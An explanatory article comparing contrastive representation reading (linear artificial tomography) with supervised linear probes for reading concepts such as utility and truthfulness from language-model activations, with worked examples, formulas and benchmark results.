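# Contrastive representation reading and supervised probing classifiers: what differs and what does not

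## Two procedures for reading a concept from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. For about a decade, researchers have studied what information these activations contain. Their standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. A supervised probe learns from examples labeled for that property. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) described another procedure, linear artificial tomography (LAT), which presents the model with texts that vary in a concept such as honesty or utility and looks for the direction along which the activations differ most. Critics replied that LAT was linear probing under a new name. Judging that criticism requires comparing the two procedures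 on the same task.

### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update at every token position and adds it to the vector there. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) also indexes activations by layer and token position, and takes them from the residual stream, the running total to which the layers add. A text of 30 tokens in a model of 40 layers yields 1,200 activations. In the models of *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of concept probes, each activation contains between 2,048 and 2,560 numbers.

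In a model that writes from left to right, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Therefore, only the last position can hold information about the whole text, so many studies read the vector there.

Both procedures assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is a vector of the same length as the activation. No single entry in the activation need correspond to a concept such as honesty or pleasantness. To score an activation for the concept, one projects it onto the direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. For example, with three entries instead of two thousand, the activation (2, −1, 3) and the direction (1, 0, 0.5) give 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5. A second text with the activation (0, 4, 1) scores 0.5, so the first text ranks higher on the concept. The score has no unit and is meaningful only in comparison with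 other scores. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of the field, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that concepts correspond to directions the linear representation hypothesis. They find much better support for a weak form, in which some concepts are linear, than for the claim that all are.

A direction also belongs to a particular layer, so "the" utility direction in a model depends on which layer is chosen. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate probe for preference at each layer of a model. The probes' scores correlated with the target at about 0.6 in layer 2, and the correlation rose smoothly to a plateau in the middle and late layers. The directions agreed with one another only from about layer 26 onward. Earlier probes also predicted the target, but along different directions.

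### The task: which scenario is more pleasant

Utility is a convenient test case because Zou and colleagues worked it through in detail and a public dataset exists for it. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues asked crowd workers to write pairs of short scenarios and rank the two scenarios in each pair by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, from the point of view of a typical person from the United States. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers removed those with substantial disagreement, which left about 23,000 pairs. In one pair, someone eats an apple because it looks tasty, and it turns out sour. That scenario is ranked as more pleasant than its companion, in which the same person eats a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent, for the same reason.

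The task requires one number per scenario. A pair counts as correct if the more pleasant scenario gets the higher number, so guessing scores 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred rankings to ratings partly because utility has no natural zero or unit. Any rescaling that keeps the order and relative spacing describes the same preferences. A projection onto a direction also has no natural zero or unit, so the task suits both procedures.

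### The supervised probe

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted linear classifiers at each layer of image-recognition networks and named them "probes". They trained the probes separately, without changing the network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. In the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the image category fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block they measured. Work on language began a little earlier. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words from word vectors. He describes every such study as having the same parts: a model, a layer from which activations are taken, a labeled dataset, a classifier, and a measure of performance such as accuracy.

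A probing classifier for utility learns from the dataset's training pairs, with the more pleasant scenario in each pair labeled 1 and the other 0. The model processes every scenario, and the last-token activation at the chosen layer is stored. A logistic regression is then fitted to these activations. It learns one weight per entry of the activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum is high for scenarios labeled 1 and low for those labeled 0. The weights form a vector with as many entries as the activation, so they define a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses this direction to score each new activation by its projection onto the weight vector. The classifier is tested by scoring pairs not used in the fitting and reporting how many it orders correctly.

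Probes need to be tested on held-out pairs. *Geometric Evolution Maps* fitted its probes on 400 examples with more than 2,000 adjustable weights, and a classifier with that many weights can usually separate its training examples perfectly whether or not the activations carry the concept. Even a good held-out score can mislead, since a probe may memorise which words go with which label. Belinkov describes a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They give each word a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. Wang and colleagues still measure their probes by this difference. Belinkov adds that the check suits properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply it to properties of whole sentences, as the utility scenarios would require.

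Like LAT, a probe can learn from differences between paired activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) takes a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, subtracts the last-token activation of one from that of the other, and trains logistic regression on the difference. Each difference enters the training data twice, once unchanged with the label 1 and once with its sign reversed and the label 0.

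For a linear probe, scoring the difference between two texts' activations is the same as scoring each text alone and subtracting. If *w* is the probe's direction and *a* and *b* are the activations, then *w*·(*a* − *b*) = *w*·*a* − *w*·*b*. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) reports that probes trained on single replies and on differences scored within two points of each other when both used the same features. The linear probe picked the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs. An earlier version of the paper, written before this remeasurement, had concluded that the model encodes human preference between two replies only as a comparison, because a probe on single replies scored 21.75%, far below chance.

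### Linear artificial tomography

Zou and colleagues divide LAT into three steps: designing a stimulus and task, collecting neural activity, and constructing a linear model. The stimulus is the text shown to the model, here a scenario. A template surrounds the stimulus with fixed wording that brings up the concept. In the utility template, the user asks the model to consider the happiness in a scenario and then gives the scenario. The assistant's turn is the unfinished sentence "The happiness of the scenario is".

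In the second step, the researcher stores the activation at the last token of the template. The model's next word would be a judgement of the happiness, so this activation should contain whatever the model has computed towards that judgement. Zou and colleagues ran this procedure on LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a chat model from Meta. The last token gave high accuracy in the middle and later layers. They also tried the position of the word "happiness" in the template, which gave high accuracy in the middle layers.

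The third step turns the activations into a direction. In the default form, the researcher groups the stimuli in pairs, subtracts one activation from the other within each pair, normalises the differences, and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Zou and colleagues call this direction, the first principal component, the reading vector. They report that 5 to 128 pairs are typically enough. If two scenarios differ mainly in how pleasant they are, their activations should differ mainly along the direction for pleasantness. Because the pairs are unsorted, some differences will point one way along that direction and some the other, but PCA can find it either way. If the scenarios differ more in length or topic, PCA may find a direction for that instead. PCA also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "more pleasant",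 so Zou and colleagues use labels to decide.

Such a subtraction works best with a contrast pair, meaning two inputs that differ in the target concept and in as little else as possible. The apple and the Tide pod come close to this. But Zou and colleagues observe that random pairs of stimuli often work well enough for a concept like utility. Contrast pairs matter more for what they call functions, which are things the model does, such as lying. For a function, the researcher builds the contrast into the template. The model receives the same statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one, and the researcher collects activations at each token of the answer.

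The method scores a new scenario with one projection of its activations onto the reading vector. In each test pair, the scenario with the higher score counts as the more pleasant. Zou and colleagues report 81.0% accuracy on utility. Supervised probes are tested the same way and use the same arithmetic to compute scores.

### Where the two definitions overlap

Zou and colleagues use PCA by default in the third step of LAT, but they leave the choice of linear model open and say it depends partly on whether labels are available. The other options they name include linear probing and the difference of means, which is the average activation of the examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. In the utility experiment, they compare five linear models, including logistic regression, and describe all five as variants of LAT. By these definitions, a researcher who puts labelled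 scenarios into the happiness template and fits a logistic regression to the last-token activations has both performed LAT and trained a supervised probe.

Later descriptions keep this ambiguity. Bartoszcze and colleagues write that in practice people who use LAT apply either a supervised linear probe or PCA, but they also discuss linear probes in a separate section. In his review, Belinkov counts methods that learn no new parameters, such as clustering the activations, as a kind of "parameter-less" probe. That definition of probing would include much of LAT.

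Researchers use the word "supervised" inconsistently. Zou and colleagues call the difference of means supervised, because one has to know which examples have the concept before averaging them. *Geometric Evolution Maps* uses the same calculation as its "unsupervised baseline", and *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses it as a "training-free" probe alongside two trained ones. Some authors evidently use "supervised" to mean that a method uses labels, and others to mean that it fits weights by optimisation.

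An experiment on the utility data shows how gradual the change from one procedure to the other can be. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied PCA without labels to either single scenarios or pair differences, then fitted a logistic regression to the resulting components. With one component, the regression learns only which end is pleasant and where the threshold lies. The first component from an OpenAI text-embedding model, with no template around the scenario, ordered 73.9% of the pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older language model, reached a similar 74.6% after training on the full labelled set. With 300 components, the labels determine 300 weights, which amounts to a supervised probe on compressed activations, and the best accuracy rose to 81.84%. Pair differences did slightly better than single scenarios, though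 Freire and colleagues have low confidence in that conclusion.

Because the definitions of the two methods overlap, a useful comparison has to look at how each is commonly practised. Supervised probing usually fits a logistic regression to labelled examples, while contrastive representation reading uses a prompt template, takes the differences between paired activations and applies PCA to them. Four differences between these practices are in dispute.

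| | Supervised probe in common practice | LAT in common practice | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | A label for every training example | No labels in the PCA itself | Does LAT do without labels, or do they enter at other points? |
| Stimuli | A labelled dataset | Texts inside a template that brings up the concept, often in pairs | How much do template and pairing add, and could a probe use them equally well? |
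| Steering | Mostly reading; some studies also alter activations | Reading, then adding or subtracting the reading vector | Does LAT's direction change what the model writes where a probe's direction does not? |
| Neuroscience framing | A measuring instrument, like a thermometer | A scan of neural activity, after brain imaging | Does the framing alter any step of the procedure? |

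## The direction each procedure computes

Once the template, layer and token position are fixed, a supervised probe and LAT start from the same stored activations and each return one vector, so they can differ only in the formula that computes it. Zou and colleagues compare five formulas on the utility data. The simplest takes the difference between the activations of two opposite words, "Love" and "Hate". K-means sorts unlabelled activations into two clusters and subtracts one cluster's centre from the other's, which is a difference of means with guessed labels. The other three, difference of means, PCA and logistic regression, are more widely used and can return quite different directions on the same data.

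### Three formulas

With *μ*₁ for the mean activation of the examples with the concept and *μ*₀ for the mean of the rest, the difference of means is

*d* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀.

With contrast pairs, a researcher can instead subtract within each pair and average the differences, which gives the same vector. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this differencing cancels whatever the two texts share. The cancellation comes from the choice of texts, though, because a topic that appears equally often in both classes adds the same amount to both averages, whether or not anyone pairs the texts.

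PCA on pair differences does depend on the pairing. The answer comes from the covariance matrix of the differences, a table that records how much each entry varies and how each two entries vary together. The first principal component is the top eigenvector of that matrix. (An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it.) Suppose each pair contains one example with the concept and one without, in random order. The covariance matrix of the differences is then

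*N* + *dd*ᵀ,

where *N* is the covariance of everything else that differs within pairs, the noise, and *dd*ᵀ is the table of products of the entries of *d*. PCA therefore returns a compromise between *d* and the direction in which the noise is largest.

For the classifier, assume that the activations of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around the class mean, and that both clouds have the same covariance *S*. Scoring activations along a direction *w* puts the two class averages *w*·*d* apart, and the scores within each class have variance *w*·*Sw*. With classes of equal size and a threshold halfway between the averages, the proportion classified correctly is

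Φ( *w*·*d* / 2√(*w*·*Sw*) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The best direction is

*w* = *S*⁻¹*d*,

known as Fisher's linear discriminant. To see why, stretch the space until the noise is equally large in every direction. In the stretched space, the best direction runs straight from one mean to the other, and undoing the stretch turns that direction into *S*⁻¹*d*. Logistic regression arrives at the same place. For two such clouds, the logarithm of the odds that an activation belongs to the first class is a weighted sum of its entries with weights *S*⁻¹*d*, so a logistic regression with enough data and no penalty on its weights converges to them.

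### An example with two entries

In a simple example, activations have only two entries. Unpleasant scenarios average (−1, 0) and pleasant ones average (1, 0), so *d* = (2, 0) and only the first entry's average depends on pleasantness. Within each group, each entry has variance 1, and the two entries have a correlation of 0.8 because something unrelated to pleasantness, such as vivid wording, tends to push both up or down together.

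Here *S*⁻¹*d* points along (1, −0.8). Its cosine with *d* is 0.78, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean a right angle. Along (1, −0.8), the class averages are still 2 apart, but the variance within each class falls from 1 to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. The classifier is right in Φ(2/1.2) = 95% of cases. Along the difference of means, the standard deviation stays at 1, and the accuracy is Φ(1) = 84%.

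The gain comes from the second entry, which contains no information about pleasantness by itself but does reveal the noise. Suppose an unpleasant scenario with vivid wording has the activation (0.2, 1.5). The difference of means uses only the 0.2, which is above the threshold of zero, so it wrongly classifies the scenario as pleasant. The classifier computes 0.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −1.0, which is below zero, so it correctly classifies the scenario as unpleasant.

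The first case for PCA is unmatched pairs, in which the pleasant and unpleasant scenarios are otherwise unrelated. Each difference then contains independent noise from both scenarios, so *N* = 2*S*, and the covariance matrix has rows (6, 1.6) and (1.6, 2). Its top eigenvector points along (1, 0.35), has a cosine of 0.94 with *d*, and classifies 78% of scenarios correctly. Relative to *d*, PCA's direction is tilted towards the main direction of the noise, while the classifier's is tilted away from it.

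Good contrast pairs remove most of this problem. If the noise in the two scenarios of a pair has a correlation of 0.9, most of it cancels in the subtraction and *N* shrinks to 0.2*S*. PCA then returns (1, 0.04), which has a cosine of 0.999 with *d* and an accuracy of 83%. With perfect pairs, PCA would return *d* exactly, but its accuracy would be 84%, still below the classifier's 95%. The subtraction removes the shared noise, so the differences contain no information about how to correct for that noise in a single text.

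If the scenarios are paired at random, without using the labels, half the pairs contain two pleasant or two unpleasant scenarios and contribute only noise. The direction becomes (1, 0.55), and accuracy falls to 75%. PCA on the individual activations gives the same direction as PCA on these random pairs' differences, because the covariance matrix of the activations is exactly half that of the differences. Zou and colleagues describe PCA on individual activations, using an unlabelled dataset, in their appendix on the utility experiment.

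| Procedure | Direction | Cosine with *d* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, *S*⁻¹*d* | (1, −0.80) | 0.78 | 95% |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1 | 84% |
| PCA, one scenario of each class, noise correlated at 0.9 | (1, 0.04) | 0.999 | 83% |
| PCA, one scenario of each class, unmatched | (1, 0.35) | 0.94 | 78% |
| PCA, random pairs or single activations | (1, 0.55) | 0.87 | 75% |

These figures leave out LAT's normalisation of each difference, which would change the PCA rows somewhat. They also hold only if the test scenarios have the same noise as the training scenarios. If the correlation of 0.8 disappeared in new texts, the classifier's correction would add noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy would drop to 78%, or to 72% if the correlation reversed to −0.8. The difference of means would stay at 84% in both cases. In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how language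 models represent true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark (2023) handle this risk by multiplying the difference of means by *S*⁻¹ only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Otherwise they use the plain difference of means.

### Logistic regression under a heavy penalty

Researchers almost always fit probes with a penalty, usually an L2 penalty, which adds (*λ*/2)|*w*|² to the average loss to keep the weights small. As the penalty grows, the direction that logistic regression finds approaches that of the difference of means.

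The derivation takes a few lines. Let *y* be 1 for an example with the concept and 0 for one without it, and let *p* be the probability that the classifier assigns to the concept. The gradient of the logistic loss for an activation *x* is (*p* − *y*)*x*. With all weights at zero and balanced classes, *p* is ½ for every example. Examples with the concept then contribute −*x*/2 and those without it +*x*/2. Each class makes up half the data, so the average gradient is

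−*μ*₁/4 + *μ*₀/4 = −*d*/4.

The gradient of the penalty is *λw*. At the minimum the two gradients add up to zero, so if *λ* is large enough to keep *w* close to zero, *w* ≈ *d*/(4*λ). The weights are tiny but point along *d*, and only their direction affects the ranking. The result also holds for unbalanced classes if the classifier has an unpenalised constant term, with the factor ¼ replaced by the product of the two class shares.

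Critics who call the difference of means ordinary probing rely on this limit, and they are right about that formula. The direction changes smoothly between the two extremes. Keeping the next term in the expansion gives the direction (*S* + 4*λI*)⁻¹*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studies this family of directions, (*S* + *kI*)⁻¹*d*, which runs from the classifier's direction at small *k* to the difference of means at large *k*. In the two-entry example, *k* = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and 92% accuracy, and *k* = 10 gives (1, −0.07) and 86%.

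PCA on well-matched pairs also gives a direction close to *d*, so a heavily penalised probe would return nearly the same vector. With unmatched pairs, PCA is a different estimator from a penalised probe, and in this example it is less accurate. As *k* goes from zero to infinity, the second entry of the probe's direction goes from −0.8 to 0 and never becomes positive, so no value of *k* gives PCA's direction, (1, 0.35).

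How close a probe comes to *d* depends on the penalty strength, the scaling of the loss and any standardisation of the activations, which papers often report only in passing. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* sets *λ* = 10 and first standardises each entry of the activations to mean zero and variance one. If the software averages the loss over examples, *k* is about 40 times the average variance of an entry, which puts the probe near the difference of means. If it sums the loss over 1,000 examples, *k* is only 0.04, and the probe is much nearer the classifier. Standardising also changes the direction the probe approaches under a heavy penalty. In the original coordinates, that direction is *d* with each entry divided by the variance of that entry in the activations, which corrects for noisy entries but ignores the correlations between them.

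### Why LAT alternates the signs

Zou and colleagues give two versions of the input to PCA. For concepts such as utility, the input is the plain difference within each pair. For functions such as honesty, it is the honest-minus-dishonest difference multiplied by (−1)ⁱ, which reverses every second difference. They don't explain this factor in the text, but the reason for it follows from how PCA works.

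Standard PCA first centres the data by subtracting their mean. If every difference is honest minus dishonest, the mean of the differences is *d*, so centring removes it and leaves only the noise. In the two-entry example, PCA would return (1, 1), the direction in which the noise is largest, with a cosine of 0.71 to *d* and an accuracy of 70%. Matching the pairs more closely would not help, since smaller noise of the same shape has the same top eigenvector. PCA reaches 70% only because (1, 1) happens to be partly aligned with *d*. If the concept lay along (1, −1), the accuracy would be 50%.

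With alternating signs, half the differences contain +*d* and half contain −*d*. Their mean is close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing, and *d* becomes a source of variance that PCA can find. PCA without centring would also work, because *dd*ᵀ is the same for *d* and −*d*.

Appendix C.1 of the paper describes the construction with randomly paired stimuli and does not mention alternating signs or centring. The two accounts are compatible because random pairing already mixes the signs. For functions, the template fixes which activation comes first, so someone has to mix the signs deliberately.

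With very few pairs, random order is less reliable than alternation. If five pairs each contain one scenario of each class, random order has a 1 in 16 chance of making all five differences point the same way, in which case centring removes *d* completely. Alternating the signs of the five differences keeps 96% of the variance that *d* contributes.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes taking the differences between paired correct and incorrect programs, centring them on their mean, and keeping the first principal component. This procedure finds the mean difference only if the signs of the differences are mixed before centring, a step that someone following a summary of the method could easily miss. Computing the difference of means directly avoids this problem and needs no separate step to determine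 the sign.

### Reading a concept and moving along it

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. In the example, making a scenario more pleasant moves its activation along (1, 0), leaving the second entry unchanged. The best direction for reading pleasantness is (1, −0.8), because it cancels the noise. Adding (1, −0.8) to an activation would raise the first entry but also lower the second, which pleasantness does not affect.

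Brain-imaging researchers had the same problem with classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, asked which methods allow conclusions about cognitive processes. A surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, for instance, needs to know where a cognitive function originates, and large classifier weights are poor evidence of that. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study that applies their method, gives an example with two measurements. One equals the behaviour to be predicted minus some noise, and the other is the noise alone. Adding the two predicts the behaviour perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the behaviour.

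The remedy is to convert the weights into what neuroscientists call an activation pattern. For a single score, this means multiplying the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the recordings and dividing by the variance of the quantity being decoded. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses this conversion because raw weights can be nonzero for brain sources that carry no relevant signal, if those weights help cancel correlated noise. In the two-entry example, the covariance matrix of the activations from both classes together has rows (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying it by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which points exactly along *d*.

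Sadeghi and Becker show that, for any *S*, multiplying *S*⁻¹*d* by the covariance of the activations returns a multiple of *d*. The covariance can be computed without labels, so someone who has the ideal classifier and a large set of unlabelled activations can recover the direction of the mean difference. The mistake in practice is treating the classifier's weights themselves as the direction of the concept.

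Marks and Tegmark make the corresponding argument for language models with a hypothetical dataset. Truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Both true and false statements vary in the unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from that feature. The difference of means recovers the truth direction if the feature is equally common among true and false statements, but if it is more common among true ones, it becomes part of *d*. For code, Ribeiro and colleagues describe the resulting choice between the difference of means, which keeps every property that systematically separates correct programs from incorrect ones, including incidental properties, and PCA, which keeps only the largest source of variation and may lose correctness altogether.

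The best vector for predicting a model's behaviour may differ from the best one for changing it even without noise. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call this a "predict/control discrepancy". They accept that a probe can pick up non-causal correlations, but suggest that models may also store the same concept along several directions. In their example, a layer multiplies information about the previous token by a matrix *A* and copies the result into the current token's activation. If toxicity in the current token lies along *v*, toxicity in the previous token lies along *Av*. A probe trained only on the last token of each prompt would learn *Av* if that token is a harmless function word. The model's next word might depend more on *v*, in which case changing its behaviour would require a different mixture of the two.

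They call this analysis speculative. If it is correct, the difference of means would also return *Av*, because the toxic and harmless examples in that dataset differ along *Av* at the last token. Correlated noise is a reason to prefer *d* to the classifier's weights, but duplicated features affect both. Only experiments that add the directions to a model's activations can show which vector changes its behaviour.

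### When the directions coincide

The classifier and the difference of means give the same direction exactly when *d* is an eigenvector of *S*, because *S*⁻¹ then changes only the length of *d*. The simplest case is noise that is uncorrelated and equally large in every entry. If the correlation in the example is set to zero, all the procedures return (1, 0) and score 84%.

PCA also requires that the concept and the noise along *d* together produce more variance than the noise in any other direction. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 again but *d* points along (1, −1), where the noise has a variance of only 0.2, compared with 1.8 along (1, 1). If *d* has length 2, all three methods find it and score 99%. If *d* has length 1.5, the classifier and the difference of means still find it and score 95%, but PCA on unmatched pairs finds (1, 1) instead and does no better than chance. PCA finds *d* again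 if the noise within each pair is correlated at 0.9.

In real models, the agreement between the two directions varies by model and concept. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means layer by layer. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. The paper attributes the lower Qwen figure to greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations, which it says rotates the decision boundary. For Gaussian classes with a common covariance, overlap alone would not rotate the boundary, because halving *d* brings the classes closer together but leaves the direction of *S*⁻¹*d* unchanged. The shape of the noise, the penalty or the limited sample must also contribute.

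Sadeghi and Becker found much larger gaps. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and measured how often a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Chance is 0.5. The two-entry example gives 0.99 for the classifier and 0.92 for the difference of means. In their tests, the best directions in their family scored between 0.96 and 0.98, and the difference of means scored between 0.60 and 0.89. Directions at the classifier end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with *d*. The best readings came when *k* was close to the average variance of an entry, so a moderate correction for the noise worked better than a full correction or none.

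Their results apply to directions computed from the formula, and a trained probe may behave differently. When there are fewer examples than entries in *d*, the estimated *S* has no inverse. As *k* approaches zero, the formula's direction approaches that of the part of *d* outside the variation seen within the classes, which is no longer Fisher's discriminant. When a logistic regression separates its training data perfectly, its boundary approaches the one with the widest margin between the two classes as the penalty approaches zero. Neither limit gives the ideal direction for the Gaussian case, *S*⁻¹*d*.

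The shortage of data also makes the classifier's direction less stable. For activations with 2,048 entries, the difference of means requires estimating 2,048 numbers, while a full covariance matrix contains about 2.1 million distinct ones. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) measured stability by splitting the topics in a dataset into halves, finding a direction from each half, and comparing the two. For English text read at the last token, the difference-of-means directions agreed at 0.86 in one model and 0.88 in a larger one, while the logistic probe weights agreed at 0.52 and 0.68. For Yoruba in the smaller model, there was almost no agreement with either method, at 0.11 for the difference of means and −0.02 for the probe. The study did not repeat the comparison at the layers where the probes were most stable, so part of the gap may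 come from the choice of layer.

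## Where the labels are in unsupervised extraction

PCA needs no labels to compute a direction, so Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised by default. The rest of the procedure depends on a person who knows the concept. Someone chooses texts that vary in it, pairs them, writes the instructions, decides which end of the direction represents more of the concept, and picks a layer. Some of these choices require only a rough idea of the concept, but others require labelled examples.

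### What a person supplies at each step

For utility, the researcher doesn't need to know which scenario is more pleasant, only that the scenarios differ more in pleasantness than in other respects. Zou and colleagues describe the input to PCA on single activations as an unlabelled dataset that "primarily varies in the concept of interest". They also report that other unlabelled datasets, and text the model generates, can work inside a template that names the concept. In that case, the researcher supplies knowledge of the concept mainly through the template.

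Random pairing, the default, requires no knowledge of individual texts, but it works less well when one class is rare. If a share *q* of the texts has the concept, a random pair contains one text of each kind with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 50% at *q* = 0.5 but only 18% at *q* = 0.9. In the two-entry example of the previous section, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 moves PCA's direction from (1, 0.55) to (1, 0.80), further towards the noise, and lowers its accuracy on a balanced test set from 75% to 72%. Balancing the stimuli requires labels, or at least a good guess at the proportions.

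For functions such as honesty, the researcher supplies much more, because they write the label into the prompt. The instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest fixes the class of every activation before the model runs, so a supervised probe could train on the same activations with the instruction as the label. Zou and colleagues call this procedure fully unsupervised because the instruction-tuning data they use as stimuli contain no honesty labels.

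Choosing the sign of the direction requires labels in the ordinary sense. After the PCA, the researcher scores the stimuli, compares the scores with binary labels, and keeps the sign that agrees better. Reversing the utility direction would turn its 81% accuracy into 19%. Choosing the layer also requires labelled examples. For the concepts of probability and risk, Zou and colleagues found the direction from 50 pairs and used another 25 to select the layer.

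Choosing the sign and the layer takes few labels. The sign is one bit of information and the choice among 40 layers is at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 more, whereas 50 labelled examples give a logistic regression up to 50 bits. Still, a handful of labels may be too few. If a direction orders 70% of pairs correctly, a majority vote of 5 labelled pairs picks the wrong sign 16% of the time, compared with 2% for 25 pairs.

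### The TruthfulQA experiment

Zou and colleagues tested how well LAT reads truthfulness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version they used, the model must pick the single true answer from several. The standard evaluation takes the answer the model gives the highest probability. LAT instead places each answer in a template about its truthfulness and takes the answer whose activation scores highest along the reading vector.

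TruthfulQA doesn't allow training on its own questions, so the researchers took their stimuli from three other sources. The first was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They used 50 examples to find the direction and 25 labelled ones to set its sign and choose the layer. (The main text takes the 25 from the benchmark's validation set, and the appendix from its training set.) The second was LLaMA-2-Chat-13B itself, which they prompted for question-answer pairs of varying truthfulness. They used five of these to find the direction and five more for the sign and layer. The third was the six sample questions in TruthfulQA's own prompt. The researchers paired each true answer with a false one generated by LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, and used all six questions both to find the direction and to set the sign and layer.

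For comparison, they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, with standard deviations over 15 trials for LAT.

| Method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Rating by the model | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT, ARC-Challenge questions | 55.0 ± 4.0 | 49.6 ± 4.6 | 65.9 ± 3.6 |
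| LAT, generated examples | 58.9 ± 0.9 | 53.1 ± 1.9 | 69.8 ± 0.3 |
| LAT, six sample questions | 58.2 ± 1.6 | 54.2 ± 0.8 | 69.8 ± 0.9 |

All three versions depend on labels. The ARC version uses the answer key for 25 examples. For the generated set, the researchers asked for answers that varied in truthfulness, then had to know which ones were truthful to set the sign. The six sample questions are closest to an ordinary labelled dataset, because each pair has one answer known to be true and one written to be false.

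The two small sets, with five or six examples each built to vary in truthfulness, averaged 60.6% and 60.7% over the three models, compared with 56.8% for the 50 ARC exam questions. This suggests that controlling what varies matters more than the number of texts, although the sets also differ in subject and style. The smaller standard deviations are weaker evidence, because the ARC trials drew new questions each time, while the trials with sample questions reused the same six.

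The choice of layer also noticeably affected the results. When Zou and colleagues picked the layer that scored best on TruthfulQA itself, the 13B model's result with the six sample questions rose from 54.2% to 64.2%. In the other eight combinations of model and stimuli, the gain was between 0.2 and 5.9 points. Nobody could obtain these higher figures in practice, because they use the test answers, but they indicate how much a better labelled validation set might add.

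Zou and colleagues conclude that LAT outperforms both other methods by a substantial margin. That holds on average, but on ARC questions the 13B model did slightly worse under LAT than when it rated the answers. The comparison is good evidence that activations contain information about truth that the standard evaluation misses. It can't show that leaving out the labels helps, because it doesn't include a supervised probe trained on the same stimuli.

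### The argument for doing without labels

Zou and colleagues claim that unlabelled stimuli contain no annotation bias, which they consider important for extracting "superhuman representations", meaning concepts that a model represents better than people do. A supervised probe learns to predict its labels, so if the annotators share a misconception, a probe that reproduces it scores better than one that reads the truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) similarly argued that people will be less able to tell whether an answer is correct as models take on harder tasks, so researchers should look for a representation of truth that doesn't depend on human judgement.

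In *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering*, a reply to a blog post that had praised the method, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the distinction matters much in practice. He pointed out that someone has to construct a dataset in which the concept is the main axis of variation, and that LAT fails if the data mostly varies along some other axis. He therefore considered such a dataset "practically similar to labeled data". He still credited the Representation Engineering paper with showing that labels are unnecessary when such a dataset can be built, but noted that Burns and colleagues had already shown this in fewer cases.

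For honesty, Greenblatt is clearly right, because the instructions are labels. For utility, the researcher needs to know less, because collecting scenarios that differ in pleasantness is easier than ranking every pair, and two people who disagree about the ranking could use the same collection. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) applied PCA to a set of persona vectors, which are directions that stand for different characters. The first principal component separated harmful characters from harmless ones, and it also detected deception and sycophancy on datasets that were not used to find it. PCA used no labels, but the set had to contain both harmful and harmless characters for this to work.

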